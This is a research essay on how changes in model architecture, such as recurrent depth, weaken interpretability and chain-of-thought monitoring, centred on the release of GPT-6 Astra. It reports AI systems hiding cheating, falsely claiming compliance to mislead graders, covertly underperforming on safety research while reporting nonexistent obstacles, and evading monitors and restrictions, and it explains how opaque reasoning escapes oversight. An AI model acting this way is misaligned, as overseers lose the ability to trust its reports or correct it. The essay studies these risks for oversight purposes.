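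The evidence for sycophancy is thin. The difference in the rating features is about the size of its standard errors (0.03 and 0.02). The responses came from a 2024 dataset that predates GPT-OSS-20B, so the features show how GPT-OSS-20B processed another model's text, not why the other model wrote it. Concern about ratings is also compatible with scheming. In one passage where the rating features were active, the concern was that a low rating could lead to changes in future versions of the model, which would also concern a model protecting a hidden objective.

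In a separate experiment, Baek and colleagues trained four models to be more sycophantic. All four became more sensitive to signs of a test, three of them significantly, with little increase in misalignment. This shows that awareness of tests can grow without scheming, but it does not identify the motive in a given frontier model. Baek and colleagues say their results do not rule out scheming.

A model that behaves well to please researchers will produce unrepresentative test results, just as a scheming one will. The motive therefore matters less for deciding how far to trust a test than for judging what risks remain afterward. A sycophantic model has no long-term objective to protect, so it has no reason to wait for an opportunity or hide its conduct from monitors. Internal methods have given developers good grounds to doubt some of their tests, but developers can't yet reliably use them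 to tell which of these two kinds of model they have.

### Explaining behavior that people could already see

Some of the most practical successes of internal methods have involved failures that were already visible in the model's behavior. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker, well before it switched languages. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for a particular kind of error in the training data, and they found examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

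Behavioral tests easily detected this problem. Testers could also have guessed the cause by varying the prompts, but researchers used the descriptions to decide what to search for, and the faulty data they found confirmed the cause independently of the descriptions. This is a good use for a tool that gets many details wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for recurring themes in its output and checking them by other means.

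Another case raised the question of whether the model was lying. An automated audit found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output and reported a different result. In one test, the researchers had rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only when the model gave its answer, not beforehand. A separate method that traces influences inside the network indicated that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied more on that result. This looks more like the model trusting its own arithmetic than planning to deceive, although it still failed to tell the user about the discrepancy.

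Internal evidence helped distinguish an accident from a cover-up in an early version of Mythos Preview. The model had been told not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task, but it wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer anyway. Anthropic found no suspicious features active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it had not meant to cheat. Once the answer appeared, features associated with cheating became strongly active. The model then submitted the answer and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. A monitor reading the chain of thought could have caught this cover-up, because the model wrote there that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight," so the internal evidence mostly helped show whether the model had meant to find the answer.

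The chain of thought was less helpful in another case, from Mythos Preview's training. The model was told not to use macros, which are small automated scripts, but it used one anyway and added a line to its code claiming it had not. A careful reviewer could have spotted the false claim, but the model did not write down why it made the claim. Descriptions of its activations suggested that the line was meant to mislead whatever was grading the task. Anthropic did not test whether this hidden reasoning caused the model to add the line.

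Investigators could see the misconduct in all of these cases without looking inside the model. Internal methods gave them a cause, or at least a good guess at one, and in the language case this led investigators to the faulty data. Nobody has shown the same success with a production model's hidden objective, and today's methods might well miss one. Even the success rate of 12% to 15% comes from a game in which the researchers already knew the flaw and which layer to read.

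## What happens to each kind of evidence when the architecture changes?

Changing the architecture can weaken internal and behavioral evidence at the same time. Simple internal methods such as linear probes have worked on unfamiliar designs within months, but methods that trace how a network computes its answers are harder to adapt, and validating any of these methods takes longer. Developers can run most behavioral tests from the first day, but some conclusions they draw from the results depend on facts about the transformer that may not be true of the next design.

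### What internal methods need from a network

A linear probe needs activations to read and some labeled examples. Steering also needs a way to write altered activations back into the network. Neither method requires researchers to know how the network divides up its work, so they can try both on almost any design.

Circuit analysis has more requirements. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce some behavior, such as repeating a name from earlier in a text. To trace one, researchers need to know which components exist and how information can travel between them. In a transformer, only attention moves information between token positions within a layer, so researchers can follow the attention patterns. Mamba has no attention, so tools that read attention patterns don't work on it. Each of its layers instead moves information through a step that mixes nearby tokens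 and a running state that summarizes the text so far.

Mixture-of-experts models keep attention but have many more possible paths. Barez and colleagues give a range of 8 to 256 or more experts per layer. Each input uses only a few experts, but researchers searching for a circuit may have to consider many combinations across layers.

### Early tests on Mamba and RWKV

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Paulo, Marshall and Belrose applied three transformer interpretability methods to two modern recurrent neural networks (RNNs), Mamba and RWKV.

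The researchers first tested steering. For each of seven behaviors, including hallucination and sycophancy, they averaged the difference in activations between answers that showed the behavior and answers that did not, then added that difference to the model's activations. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, steering changed the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. It had almost no effect on some behaviors. A larger RWKV model responded less strongly than a Llama transformer on some behaviors, but more consistently.

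They also tried adding a steering vector to the running state, which transformers do not have. This worked, but combining it with activation steering increased the effect only slightly, perhaps because activation steering already alters the state.

The second method, the tuned lens, trains a small translator for each layer to turn that layer's activations into a guess at the next token. The guesses improved steadily with depth in Mamba, as they do in transformers. But in Mamba's earliest layers the lens returned the current input token, because Mamba uses the same matrix for input and output tokens. Someone unaware of the shared matrix could mistake the returned token for a prediction.

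The third experiment is the most relevant to hidden objectives. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer questions falsely when the prompt mentioned "Bob" and truthfully when it mentioned "Alice." They trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. Several kinds of probe recovered the right answer from Mamba's activations even though the model gave the wrong one. These probes scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. Probes that learned without labels did worse on both Mamba and the transformer.

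These results are encouraging for probes and steering, but the models were small and the researchers had planted the false answers themselves. Mamba and RWKV also share an important feature with today's transformers. Each layer ℓ adds its result to a running total,

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ),

where h_ℓ is the activation entering the layer and F_ℓ is what the layer computes. The tuned lens depends on this structure, and also on where the network rescales its activations. Paulo and colleagues were not even sure that the lens would suit the original 2017 transformer, which rescales them at a different point. Success on two designs that resemble transformers in this respect is weaker evidence about a design that does not.

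### Newer work on other designs

Since then, researchers have also adapted knowledge editing (changing facts stored in a model) and some ways of evaluating circuits to state-space models, the family that includes Mamba. Barez and colleagues describe the results as mixed but think several findings about transformers may reflect general properties of neural networks. Researchers developed circuit analysis itself on convolutional networks, which process images, before applying it to language.

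Text diffusion models cause a different problem because they write many tokens at once and revise them over several steps. Much interpretability work treats a single predicted token as the sign of what a model is about to do. For example, a researcher might look for whatever makes "yes" more likely than "no" as the first word of a reply to a harmful request. But a diffusion model may fill in the end of the reply before it settles on the beginning. Barez and colleagues think understanding of these models is still lacking.

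Findings on looped models, another name for models with recurrent depth, are more encouraging. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that their activations often settle into a repeating cycle, in which each block of layers produces nearly the same output on every loop, but different blocks produce different outputs. Within each loop, the computation often resembles that of an ordinary model.

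If this holds for frontier models, researchers could reuse much of what they know. Once the cycle has settled, a probe trained on one loop should work on the next. It might fail on earlier loops, when the activations are still changing, or on a model that never settles. These failures could be hard to notice because the probe would still return a score.

### How long have the lags been?

For the transformer, the main milestones were *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the first general framework for tracing circuits; Anthropic's use of sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was already in commercial use; and Anthropic's use of steering to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. For recurrent depth, the starting point is a language model published by Geiping and colleagues. *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (2026), a later study of such a model, cites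 an attempt by Lu and colleagues to decode the model's reasoning.

| Architecture | Milestone | Date | Time since the design appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (June 2017) | Framework for circuits | December 2021 | 4.5 years |
| | Sparse autoencoders on a production model | May 2024 | 7 years |
| | Steering in a pre-release audit | September 2025 | 8 years |
| Mamba (December 2023) | Early transfer study | April 2024 | 4 months |
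| Recurrent-depth language model (February 2025) | Early decoding study | July 2025 | 5 months |
| | Analysis of computation across loops | April 2026 | 14 months |

The lags in the table end at different achievements, so the much shorter later ones are not directly comparable with the transformer's. Mamba's four-month lag ended when tools ran and gave sensible results on small models. The transformer's eight-year lag ended when a developer used a tool to test a frontier model before release. No one has published a case of a method reaching that point on Mamba or on a looped model.

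Some research was still at an early stage twenty months after the recurrent-depth model appeared. *Inside the Loop* (2026), for example, studied looped transformers on an artificial task, permutation traversal. Small tasks are a sensible place to start because researchers can know the right answer, but studying them is far from doing an alignment audit.

Even a careful explanation of a small network can be wrong. Barez and colleagues describe a series of attempts to explain how networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Researchers proposed one algorithm in 2023, others argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered a different one, and a third team found in 2025 that both were incomplete. If the first explanation had been part of a safety case, the developer would have relied on it for about a year before anyone corrected it.

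An interpretability lag therefore continues after the first tool works, because researchers still have to validate the tool on models of the new design, ideally large ones. Barez and colleagues point out that a steering vector that stops working produces no error message. The model behaves as if nobody had steered it, and a developer could mistake that for reassuring behavior.

The lag starts when a developer adopts a design for a frontier model, so it can be shorter than the times in the table. Researchers had about 19 months to study published looped models before the release of GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, though OpenAI says it limited the extent. Outside researchers get no such head start on a design that a developer keeps secret.

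These few cases suggest that simple tools could run on a new design within months of its publication. Validating them well enough for an audit might take another year or more, and circuit analysis might take even longer. This timeline is a rough guess because nobody has yet completed the process for any major departure from the transformer.

### Could networks be easier to read than researchers assumed?

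In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who helped develop circuit analysis, claimed that neural networks may be easier to read than the field has assumed. If he is right, future lags could be shorter.

Cammarata disputes superposition, the usual explanation of why single neurons are hard to interpret. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explained how this can happen when a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. The concepts share neurons, which causes little confusion as long as few of them occur at once. This account is a large part of why researchers train sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

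If individual neurons were readable, researchers could skip this step and start on a new model sooner. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 paper with a related claim in its title, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. If a few neurons account for a behavior, researchers may not need a separate dictionary to find them.

But there are good reasons for doubt. A network may not use a neuron the way its label suggests, even if the label is clear and plausible, so researchers would still have to test the neuron's effect on behavior. A mostly readable network could still have a hidden objective in the part researchers can't read. Success on one architecture also would not show that the next would be as easy to read. Researchers had read many features of image networks by 2020 but still had to develop new methods for language models.

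Cammarata's claim could therefore justify some optimism about how soon the first readings will arrive, but less about how soon a developer could trust them to rule something out.

### The limit on unwritten reasoning

Behavioral safety arguments also make assumptions about architecture. Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos Preview assumes that unwritten reasoning has to fit within a single forward pass, and that experience with similar earlier models is a guide to the next one.

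Anthropic considered a possible way around the limit on unwritten reasoning. Mythos Preview benefits slightly from meaningless filler, such as "1 2 3," in place of written reasoning, apparently because the extra forward passes let it do some useful computation. But it has to do that computation almost entirely in parallel, since one pass over the filler cannot build on the final result of another. Anthropic therefore thinks this hidden reasoning is much weaker than ordinary written reasoning.

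The limit supports Anthropic's case for monitoring as well as its case for alignment. The model would have to carry out a complex plan to copy itself to an outside computer and keep running there. Anthropic thinks the model would probably have to reveal that plan in its written reasoning, where a monitor could find it. Anthropic makes a similar point about a model secretly corrupting its successor's training data.

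A new architecture could therefore weaken the case for monitoring even if nobody changed the monitors, which losing interpretability alone would not do.

### How recurrent depth loosens the limit

In an ordinary model with 100 layers, the last layer can pass its results back to the first layer only through a written token. A token carries far less information than an activation vector, which contains thousands of numbers.

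A model with recurrent depth sends the activations from the last layer back to the first and runs the same layers again. If it loops through 100 layers 8 times, it performs 800 sequential layer steps for each token, which takes more computation but no additional layers. Many designs loop only some of their layers in the same way.

If a deceptive plan takes 300 sequential layer steps, the ordinary model would need at least three forward passes, so it would have to pass its intermediate results through written tokens at least twice. The looped model could finish the plan before writing anything, so a monitor that reads the text might see only a harmless first word.

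Sheffield and colleagues give a formula for estimating a standard transformer's opaque serial depth, its longest unreadable computation:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of each activation vector, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because a network can add n numbers in pairs, which takes about log₂ n rounds.

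For 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 262,144 tokens, the formula gives a depth of 100 × (52 + 18 + 17) = 8,700. Looping all the layers 8 times raises this to 69,600. Among open models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, so this hypothetical model would have about four times the highest known depth.

Looping does not always make this much difference. Replacing 120 ordinary layers with 60 layers that run twice leaves the depth about the same. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, argues that reusing layers does not in itself suppress the chain of thought. A looped model may need to write out less of its reasoning, but so may a larger ordinary model.

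This is a good objection to treating every looped model as dangerous. The concern is that developers can easily add depth. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that even doubling depth through looping would match years of growth in ordinary models that reason in text.

If a model's activations settle after four loops, the next four may add little. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* notes that extra loops on the same token should eventually stop helping. This puts a practical limit on hidden reasoning. A classic recurrent network, which carries a hidden state through the whole text, does not have this limit.

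Continuous latent reasoning, which replaces written reasoning with a sequence of vectors, weakens the limit further. With a depth of 8,700 per pass, a model that took 10,000 such steps in a row would have an opaque depth of 87 million, a far larger increase than eight loops would produce.

Sharing stored activations across loops could remove the limit for looped models too. When a transformer processes a new token, it reads stored activations from earlier tokens. Normally each layer reads only what earlier tokens had produced by the same depth, so information never moves from a late layer back to an early one. A looped model could save memory by using one store for all its loops. The first loop on a new token might then read results from the last loop on the previous token, and the hidden computation could continue from token to token. At 800 steps per token, 1,000 tokens would allow a chain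 of 800,000 steps. In a September 2026 LessWrong post, the user MBaert warned that this kind of sharing may undermine the limit. The number of loops is therefore not enough to judge how much a model can reason without writing.

Mamba is recurrent in a different sense, because it carries information from token to token instead of repeating layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the opaque depth of a general recurrent network can grow in proportion to the length of the text. But Mamba and RWKV restrict how they update their state so that a computer can combine the updates in pairs, much as it can when adding a list of numbers. Their opaque depth should therefore grow only logarithmically with the length of the text, so they probably weaken the limit much less than a general recurrent network would.

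Some recent models are harder to classify. Kimi K3, an open model that uses recurrent components called Gated DeltaNets, has considerably more opaque depth per layer than standard transformers. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has high opaque depth per layer, but they attribute this to a flaw in their measure, which counts a long chain of very small calculations as substantial reasoning.

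### Why older models become a weaker guide

Anthropic's second assumption lets it take reassurance from the clean record of earlier models, but only about a new model "with traits broadly similar to these past models." A large design change could alter the trait that matters most, the model's ability to conceal. If the new model can do more reasoning without text, Anthropic's tests of earlier models may underestimate how well it can keep a secret. A year of clean behavior from the older models would then be weaker evidence about the new model, though still good evidence about the older ones.

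The same training might also have different effects on a different architecture, because architectures may differ in how they generalize from limited examples. Two networks could both learn to report errors in every training task, yet only one might do so on an unfamiliar task. Anthropic already considers alignment so sensitive to fine-tuning details that its conclusions about alignment do not automatically extend even to similar later models.

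But some past experience remains useful when the architecture changes. Training data and scoring rules probably influence a model's aims at least as much as its layer arrangement does, and a developer can keep the data and rules the same. Anthropic's review of whether its training tasks reward power-seeking would apply to any architecture. The finding that looped models often compute in much the same way as ordinary ones also suggests some continuity.

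The size of the change therefore matters. Running 60 layers twice in place of 120 layers would be a small step, and it would be strange to discard years of experience over it. A switch to continuous latent reasoning would be much larger. The first model of that kind would have no close predecessors with a long record of use, and longer testing before release could only partly make up for this.

### When both kinds of evidence weaken together

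Continuous latent reasoning is the clearest example of a change that weakens both kinds of evidence, because it moves reasoning from text into vectors that researchers cannot yet read reliably.

Google's text diffusion model, DiffusionGemma, shows that the two kinds of evidence can depend closely on each other. The model passes an intermediate version of its text from each revision step to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculated an upper bound on the model's opaque depth of 608,016 if people cannot read these intermediate versions, which is 28.6 times the bound for the comparable Gemma 4 model. If people can read them, the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's.

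The model is the same in both calculations. A reliable way to read its intermediate states would therefore add internal evidence and also strengthen the behavioral evidence, by restoring much of the argument that the model cannot reason at length out of sight. During an interpretability lag, a cautious developer would have to use the higher figure.

A change in architecture does not always weaken both kinds of evidence. Mixture-of-experts models make circuits harder to trace, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues think these models probably have less opaque depth than ordinary models of similar capacity. An example with 11 billion active parameters had a calculated depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, since the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers and its depth was calculated for a much shorter text.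 Still, a developer that adopted this design could lose some internal evidence while its chain-of-thought monitor remained as useful as before.

### Which behavioral tests still work?

Changing the architecture has the least effect on tests that score only what a model does, and logs of its commands and network traffic can be read the same way on any architecture. Limits on its permissions also work without anyone knowing how it reasons, although a more capable model may be better at getting around them.

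Some tests of concealment are also unaffected. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a secret password and had another AI model try to extract it over a long conversation. No recent Claude model could reliably keep it secret. Since the test depends on what the model reveals in conversation, a developer could repeat it on a new design instead of relying on assumptions based on older models.

A developer can also measure how much the limit on unwritten reasoning has loosened by giving the old and new models the same problems, forbidding written reasoning, and comparing the results. Gould, Ward and colleagues have already estimated how long a task frontier models can complete without a chain of thought. If the new model does much better, the developer knows that its chain-of-thought monitor covers less of the model's reasoning. A poor result is less informative, because the model might be underperforming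 deliberately.

In some looped models, the developer can choose the number of loops after training, so the deployed model may run more loops than it did in the tests. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* found that models with stable internal cycles behave predictably when they run for more loops. For a model without that stability, a clean result at 4 loops might be weak evidence of how it behaves at 16, so the developer should repeat the tests at the highest number of loops it plans to use.

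## What happened when GPT-6 Astra was released with a reported change of architecture?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, two days after The Information, a technology news site, reported that the model used recurrent depth. OpenAI justified the release by citing Astra's good behavior in alignment tests. OpenAI's other tests showed that Astra's chain of thought had become much less useful to a monitor.

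### What OpenAI has confirmed

*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) traces the report to an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development." "Neuralese" is a nickname for model reasoning in a form people cannot read. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied publicly that Astra was not a neuralese model. He said the depth of its computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4," which OpenAI released in 2023. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and he promised more details of the architecture later.

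News accounts of OpenAI's position differ. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, treats recurrent depth as a fact and reports that OpenAI staff said they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, writes that OpenAI disputes The Information's reporting but doesn't say which part. OpenAI may have been disputing the effect on monitoring rather than the technique itself. In December, a LessWrong post still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer. The report of recurrence is credible and Pachocki did not deny it, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed it.

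Pachocki's figure puts a useful limit on the change. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, a number chosen only for illustration, Astra could perform up to 200 sequential layer steps per token, which is far from fully hidden reasoning. But the figure may not cover computation that continues from token to token through shared stored activations.

### Why researchers were alarmed

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, wrote that the reported change, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date." In a post that TechCrunch quoted and Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reprinted, he worried mainly that developers could scale up opaque reasoning until a model did nearly all its thinking without text. He hoped OpenAI would go no further.

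Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, said he did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. He worried that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence enormously. Zvi Mowshowitz saw a threat to a taboo that OpenAI and Anthropic had helped establish, and thought laws might be needed to prevent a race to the bottom.

That taboo had some written basis. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025), which Pachocki co-wrote, had called the readability of models' reasoning a fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that people on both sides of the Astra dispute had signed the paper, and that the European Union's code of practice turns the paper's request for reporting into a filing with the EU's AI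 Office.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, gave a more practical reason. In July, OpenAI models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative, and investigators worked out what happened largely by reading the models' chains of thought. Wildeford told Kahn that moving away from this kind of evidence would be the wrong direction.

Several OpenAI researchers thought the report had caused undue alarm. Pachocki expected chain-of-thought monitoring to get harder, but for reasons that did not depend on the architecture. Hashim described the reported change as a very small but potentially significant step toward neuralese.

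The two sides disagree less about Astra than their language suggests. Several of the alarmed experts told Kahn that they were mainly worried about the precedent, because other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Measurements of Astra can't show whether that will happen. Recurrent depth makes a model cheaper to run for a given level of performance, so companies have an obvious incentive to use more of it. Even if OpenAI keeps to its own limit, its use of the technique could make it harder for safety staff at a competitor to argue for one.

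### How OpenAI measured monitorability

The most detailed evidence about Astra itself comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which mostly compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, the preceding flagship model. In the standard tests, one model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. For example, the testers might add a hint to the problem and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the answer. In other tests, the monitor must determine which steps the model took, or whether it cheated on a coding task.

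OpenAI scores the monitor with a measure called g-mean², which *Monitoring Monitorability* defines as

g-mean² = TPR × TNR,

where TPR is the share of positive cases the monitor detects and TNR is the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it clears nothing.

OpenAI ran each test with three kinds of monitor. One read only the chain of thought, another read only the actions and final answers, and the third, which is the kind OpenAI uses in production, read everything. When the model was under no pressure to hide, the chain-of-thought monitor and the monitor that read everything both did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. The monitor that read only actions and final answers did better on Astra.

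Chain-of-thought monitorability dropped mostly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none, so the evidence the monitor needed was often missing. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer passages of similar length, except in two sets of tests. In those, the testers' intervention changed Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a plausible reason unrelated to the intervention.

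The improvement in monitoring from actions is also only partly reassuring. In some tests, Astra was more open in its final answers about what had influenced it. In another, it intended to conceal a leak as much as Sol did but was worse at hiding it.

### How the results changed under pressure

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could control its reasoning text or avoid monitors on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran some related tests.

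| Measurement | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about the form or content of its reasoning, in passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens | OpenAI | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed such an instruction in a separate test | UK AISI | 48% | 93% |
| Length of math problem, in human working time, that it solves half the time without written reasoning | UK AISI | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
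| Deliberate wrong answers detected from the chain of thought, after instructions to avoid detection | OpenAI | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI published a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. This was reassuring because a model that cannot shape its reasoning text on request probably cannot shape it to deceive a monitor either. The first row shows that Astra often can shape its reasoning on request, so that reassurance does not apply to it.

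The last row covers a test in which the testers told Astra to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge. When they added only that someone was monitoring its reasoning, the monitor detected about as much sandbagging as before. But in a different test, where OpenAI had instructed Astra to attack a forbidden target, merely mentioning a chain-of-thought monitor made that monitor substantially less effective.

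Access to actions often made up for the loss. A monitor that read everything caught every successful attack on the forbidden target, and a specialized monitor that also read everything caught nearly all attempts to sabotage a copy of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's production system was worse at detecting sabotage, and sometimes didn't give an incident high enough priority to alert the security team immediately.

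Sandbagging is hard to tell from honest failure, as the 2025 sandbagging game had shown. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring detected almost no sandbagging by either model on the dangerous-knowledge questions, even with the full record. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

One result supports Pachocki's claim that Astra still has to write out its longer reasoning. OpenAI asked the model to work on a coding task while secretly solving math problems that normally take it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor that read everything always noticed. OpenAI therefore thinks evasion is mostly a risk for misconduct that requires little reasoning. The range of such misconduct may be growing quickly, since Astra can now do some kinds of math that take humans half an hour without writing out any reasoning itself.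 UK AISI cautioned that the half-hour figure might be too high if similar problems had appeared in Astra's training data.

### The evidence behind the release

OpenAI did not claim that these results were good. It said it was confident in releasing Astra because alignment tests showed that the model was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions.

When a computer system gave a warning or denied access, Astra looked for a way around the restriction in 19% of trials, compared with 64% for Sol. In unusually difficult hacking exercises, Astra never mounted a substantial attack on a planted, off-limits target, while Sol did so 55.4% of the time. When neither had the confirmation policy that users get by default, Astra caused unintended harm, such as unauthorized purchases or data leaks, in 3.4% of simulated workplace tasks, compared with 18.8% for Sol.

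OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given Codex, its coding agent, and compared how Astra and Sol continued them. Its monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol, a drop of 53%. But OpenAI says it judged misalignment in these tasks from the chain of thought, and Astra's reveals less, so the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misconduct. If, hypothetically, it caught 80% of Sol's serious cases but only 40% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, a drop of only 7%.

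The tests that scored actions directly do not have this problem, so Astra probably did behave better in the situations OpenAI tested. However, evaluation awareness is still a problem for these tests. Astra wrote that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Removing the tasks in which either model wrote this left the difference in serious flags about the same, at 57%. That check cannot remove cases where a model was aware of the test but did not write it down, which matter more in a model that writes down less of its reasoning.

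Anthropic had used activation steering on this problem. OpenAI's account of Astra's alignment and monitorability reports no steering experiment, probe for deception or other reading of activations, though it names activation monitoring as an alternative the company is investigating. OpenAI did use probes to identify refusals in biology tests, but only to correct its estimates of the model's capabilities. It wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, that its findings showed the importance of auditing techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

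The release therefore supports the claim that an interpretability lag does not stop releases. OpenAI released its most capable model to the public with an alignment case that did not require evidence from the model's internals, so a lack of that evidence could not have delayed the case. The release is weaker support for the claim that a lag is harmless, because OpenAI acknowledged at the same time that its behavioral evidence had become less informative.

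But the case may not involve a lag. OpenAI has not said that its internal tools failed on Astra. If the model loops only a little, probes and steering could well have worked on it with some refitting. OpenAI may have left internal methods out of its argument for the same reasons developers left them out before any change of architecture.

### What outside evaluators could inspect

UK AISI could read Astra's raw reasoning and found it compressed but generally understandable, with more phrases of unclear meaning than in earlier models. It did not have time to finish testing monitorability in longer autonomous tasks, so it made no claim about whether Astra could evade monitors in practice.

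Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra and could see its chain of thought for two of them. It found low rates of misbehavior, but at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in 50.6% of samples that it was being evaluated. Given this level of evaluation awareness and the short testing time, Apollo judged that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. In its accounts of this work, OpenAI does not describe giving either group access to weights or activations.

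In UK AISI's alignment tests, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 samples from simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The number fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. Astra often wrote that the environment might be a simulation, so it is unclear whether it would do the same in a real one. UK AISI was running further experiments to find out. OpenAI released the model and included this result in its system card.

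UK AISI also checked whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research without being told to, and found no instances. OpenAI's researchers later noticed similar behavior in their own work. According to Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra abandoned working solutions on safety tasks and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behavior as misalignment.

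The researchers then built a behavioral test for it, giving Astra matched coding tasks and describing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on the tasks described as safety research and about 16% on those described as capabilities work. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. Sol had shown no such difference.

Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought Astra might find the tasks suspicious and prefer not to refuse openly. A method that could tell these motives apart by examining the model's internals would be valuable, although researchers have struggled to do this with current methods. Attentive staff and a well-designed comparison were enough to find the problem, but they found it only after the release.

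### How much was due to the architecture?

In September, OpenAI said it was "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not explain why Astra had become better at controlling its chain of thought. This ability had grown during reinforcement learning, which it had not usually done in earlier models. OpenAI was also fairly confident that it had not directly rewarded or penalized the content of the reasoning to any significant degree. It was still looking for the cause.

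That statement covered control of the reasoning text, but not Astra's ability to work without it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 10, 2026) treats the two as separate proxies for monitorability and names four factors that affect them.

| Factor | Effect that OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Models that predict text better can reason better without a chain of thought |
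| Architecture | Some changes also improve reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the chain of thought |
| Model-generated data | Can increase control over the chain of thought |

According to the study's summary, architecture played a role, but the summary doesn't quantify it. This is compatible with the September statement, because a change of architecture could have helped Astra reason without text even if it didn't affect Astra's control over the text it wrote. However, OpenAI had already noticed that the two abilities rose together, which makes them hard to separate completely.

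Better pretraining is a strong alternative explanation. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that base models with lower perplexity, which means they predict text better, consistently do more without a chain of thought. UK AISI's estimate of Astra's math ability without a chain of thought was almost nine times its estimate for Sol. If Astra's depth is within a factor of two of a 2023 model's, depth alone probably does not explain such a large difference.

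Cost is another confounder, because pressure to cut costs could make an ordinary transformer less monitorable and could also encourage a developer to add loops. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia's account of the November study, OpenAI had earlier found that a smaller model with long reasoning could sometimes match a larger one with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to monitor but takes more computation, so a company that serves millions of requests has a reason to prefer the model that writes less. OpenAI told Mills that Astra's reduced writing was not intentional.

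Comparing Sol with Astra cannot separate these causes, because OpenAI changed several things between the two models. A cleaner experiment would train two models with the same data and methods but loop the layers in only one. The proxies have limits too. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. OpenAI still concluded that models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable.

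If architecture played only a small part, Astra is a poor example of a new design damaging behavioral evidence. But an interpretability lag would be no less important, because the chain of thought would then be losing value even on familiar architectures. A developer that later made a larger architectural change would lose its internal methods when it had less behavioral evidence to rely on.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

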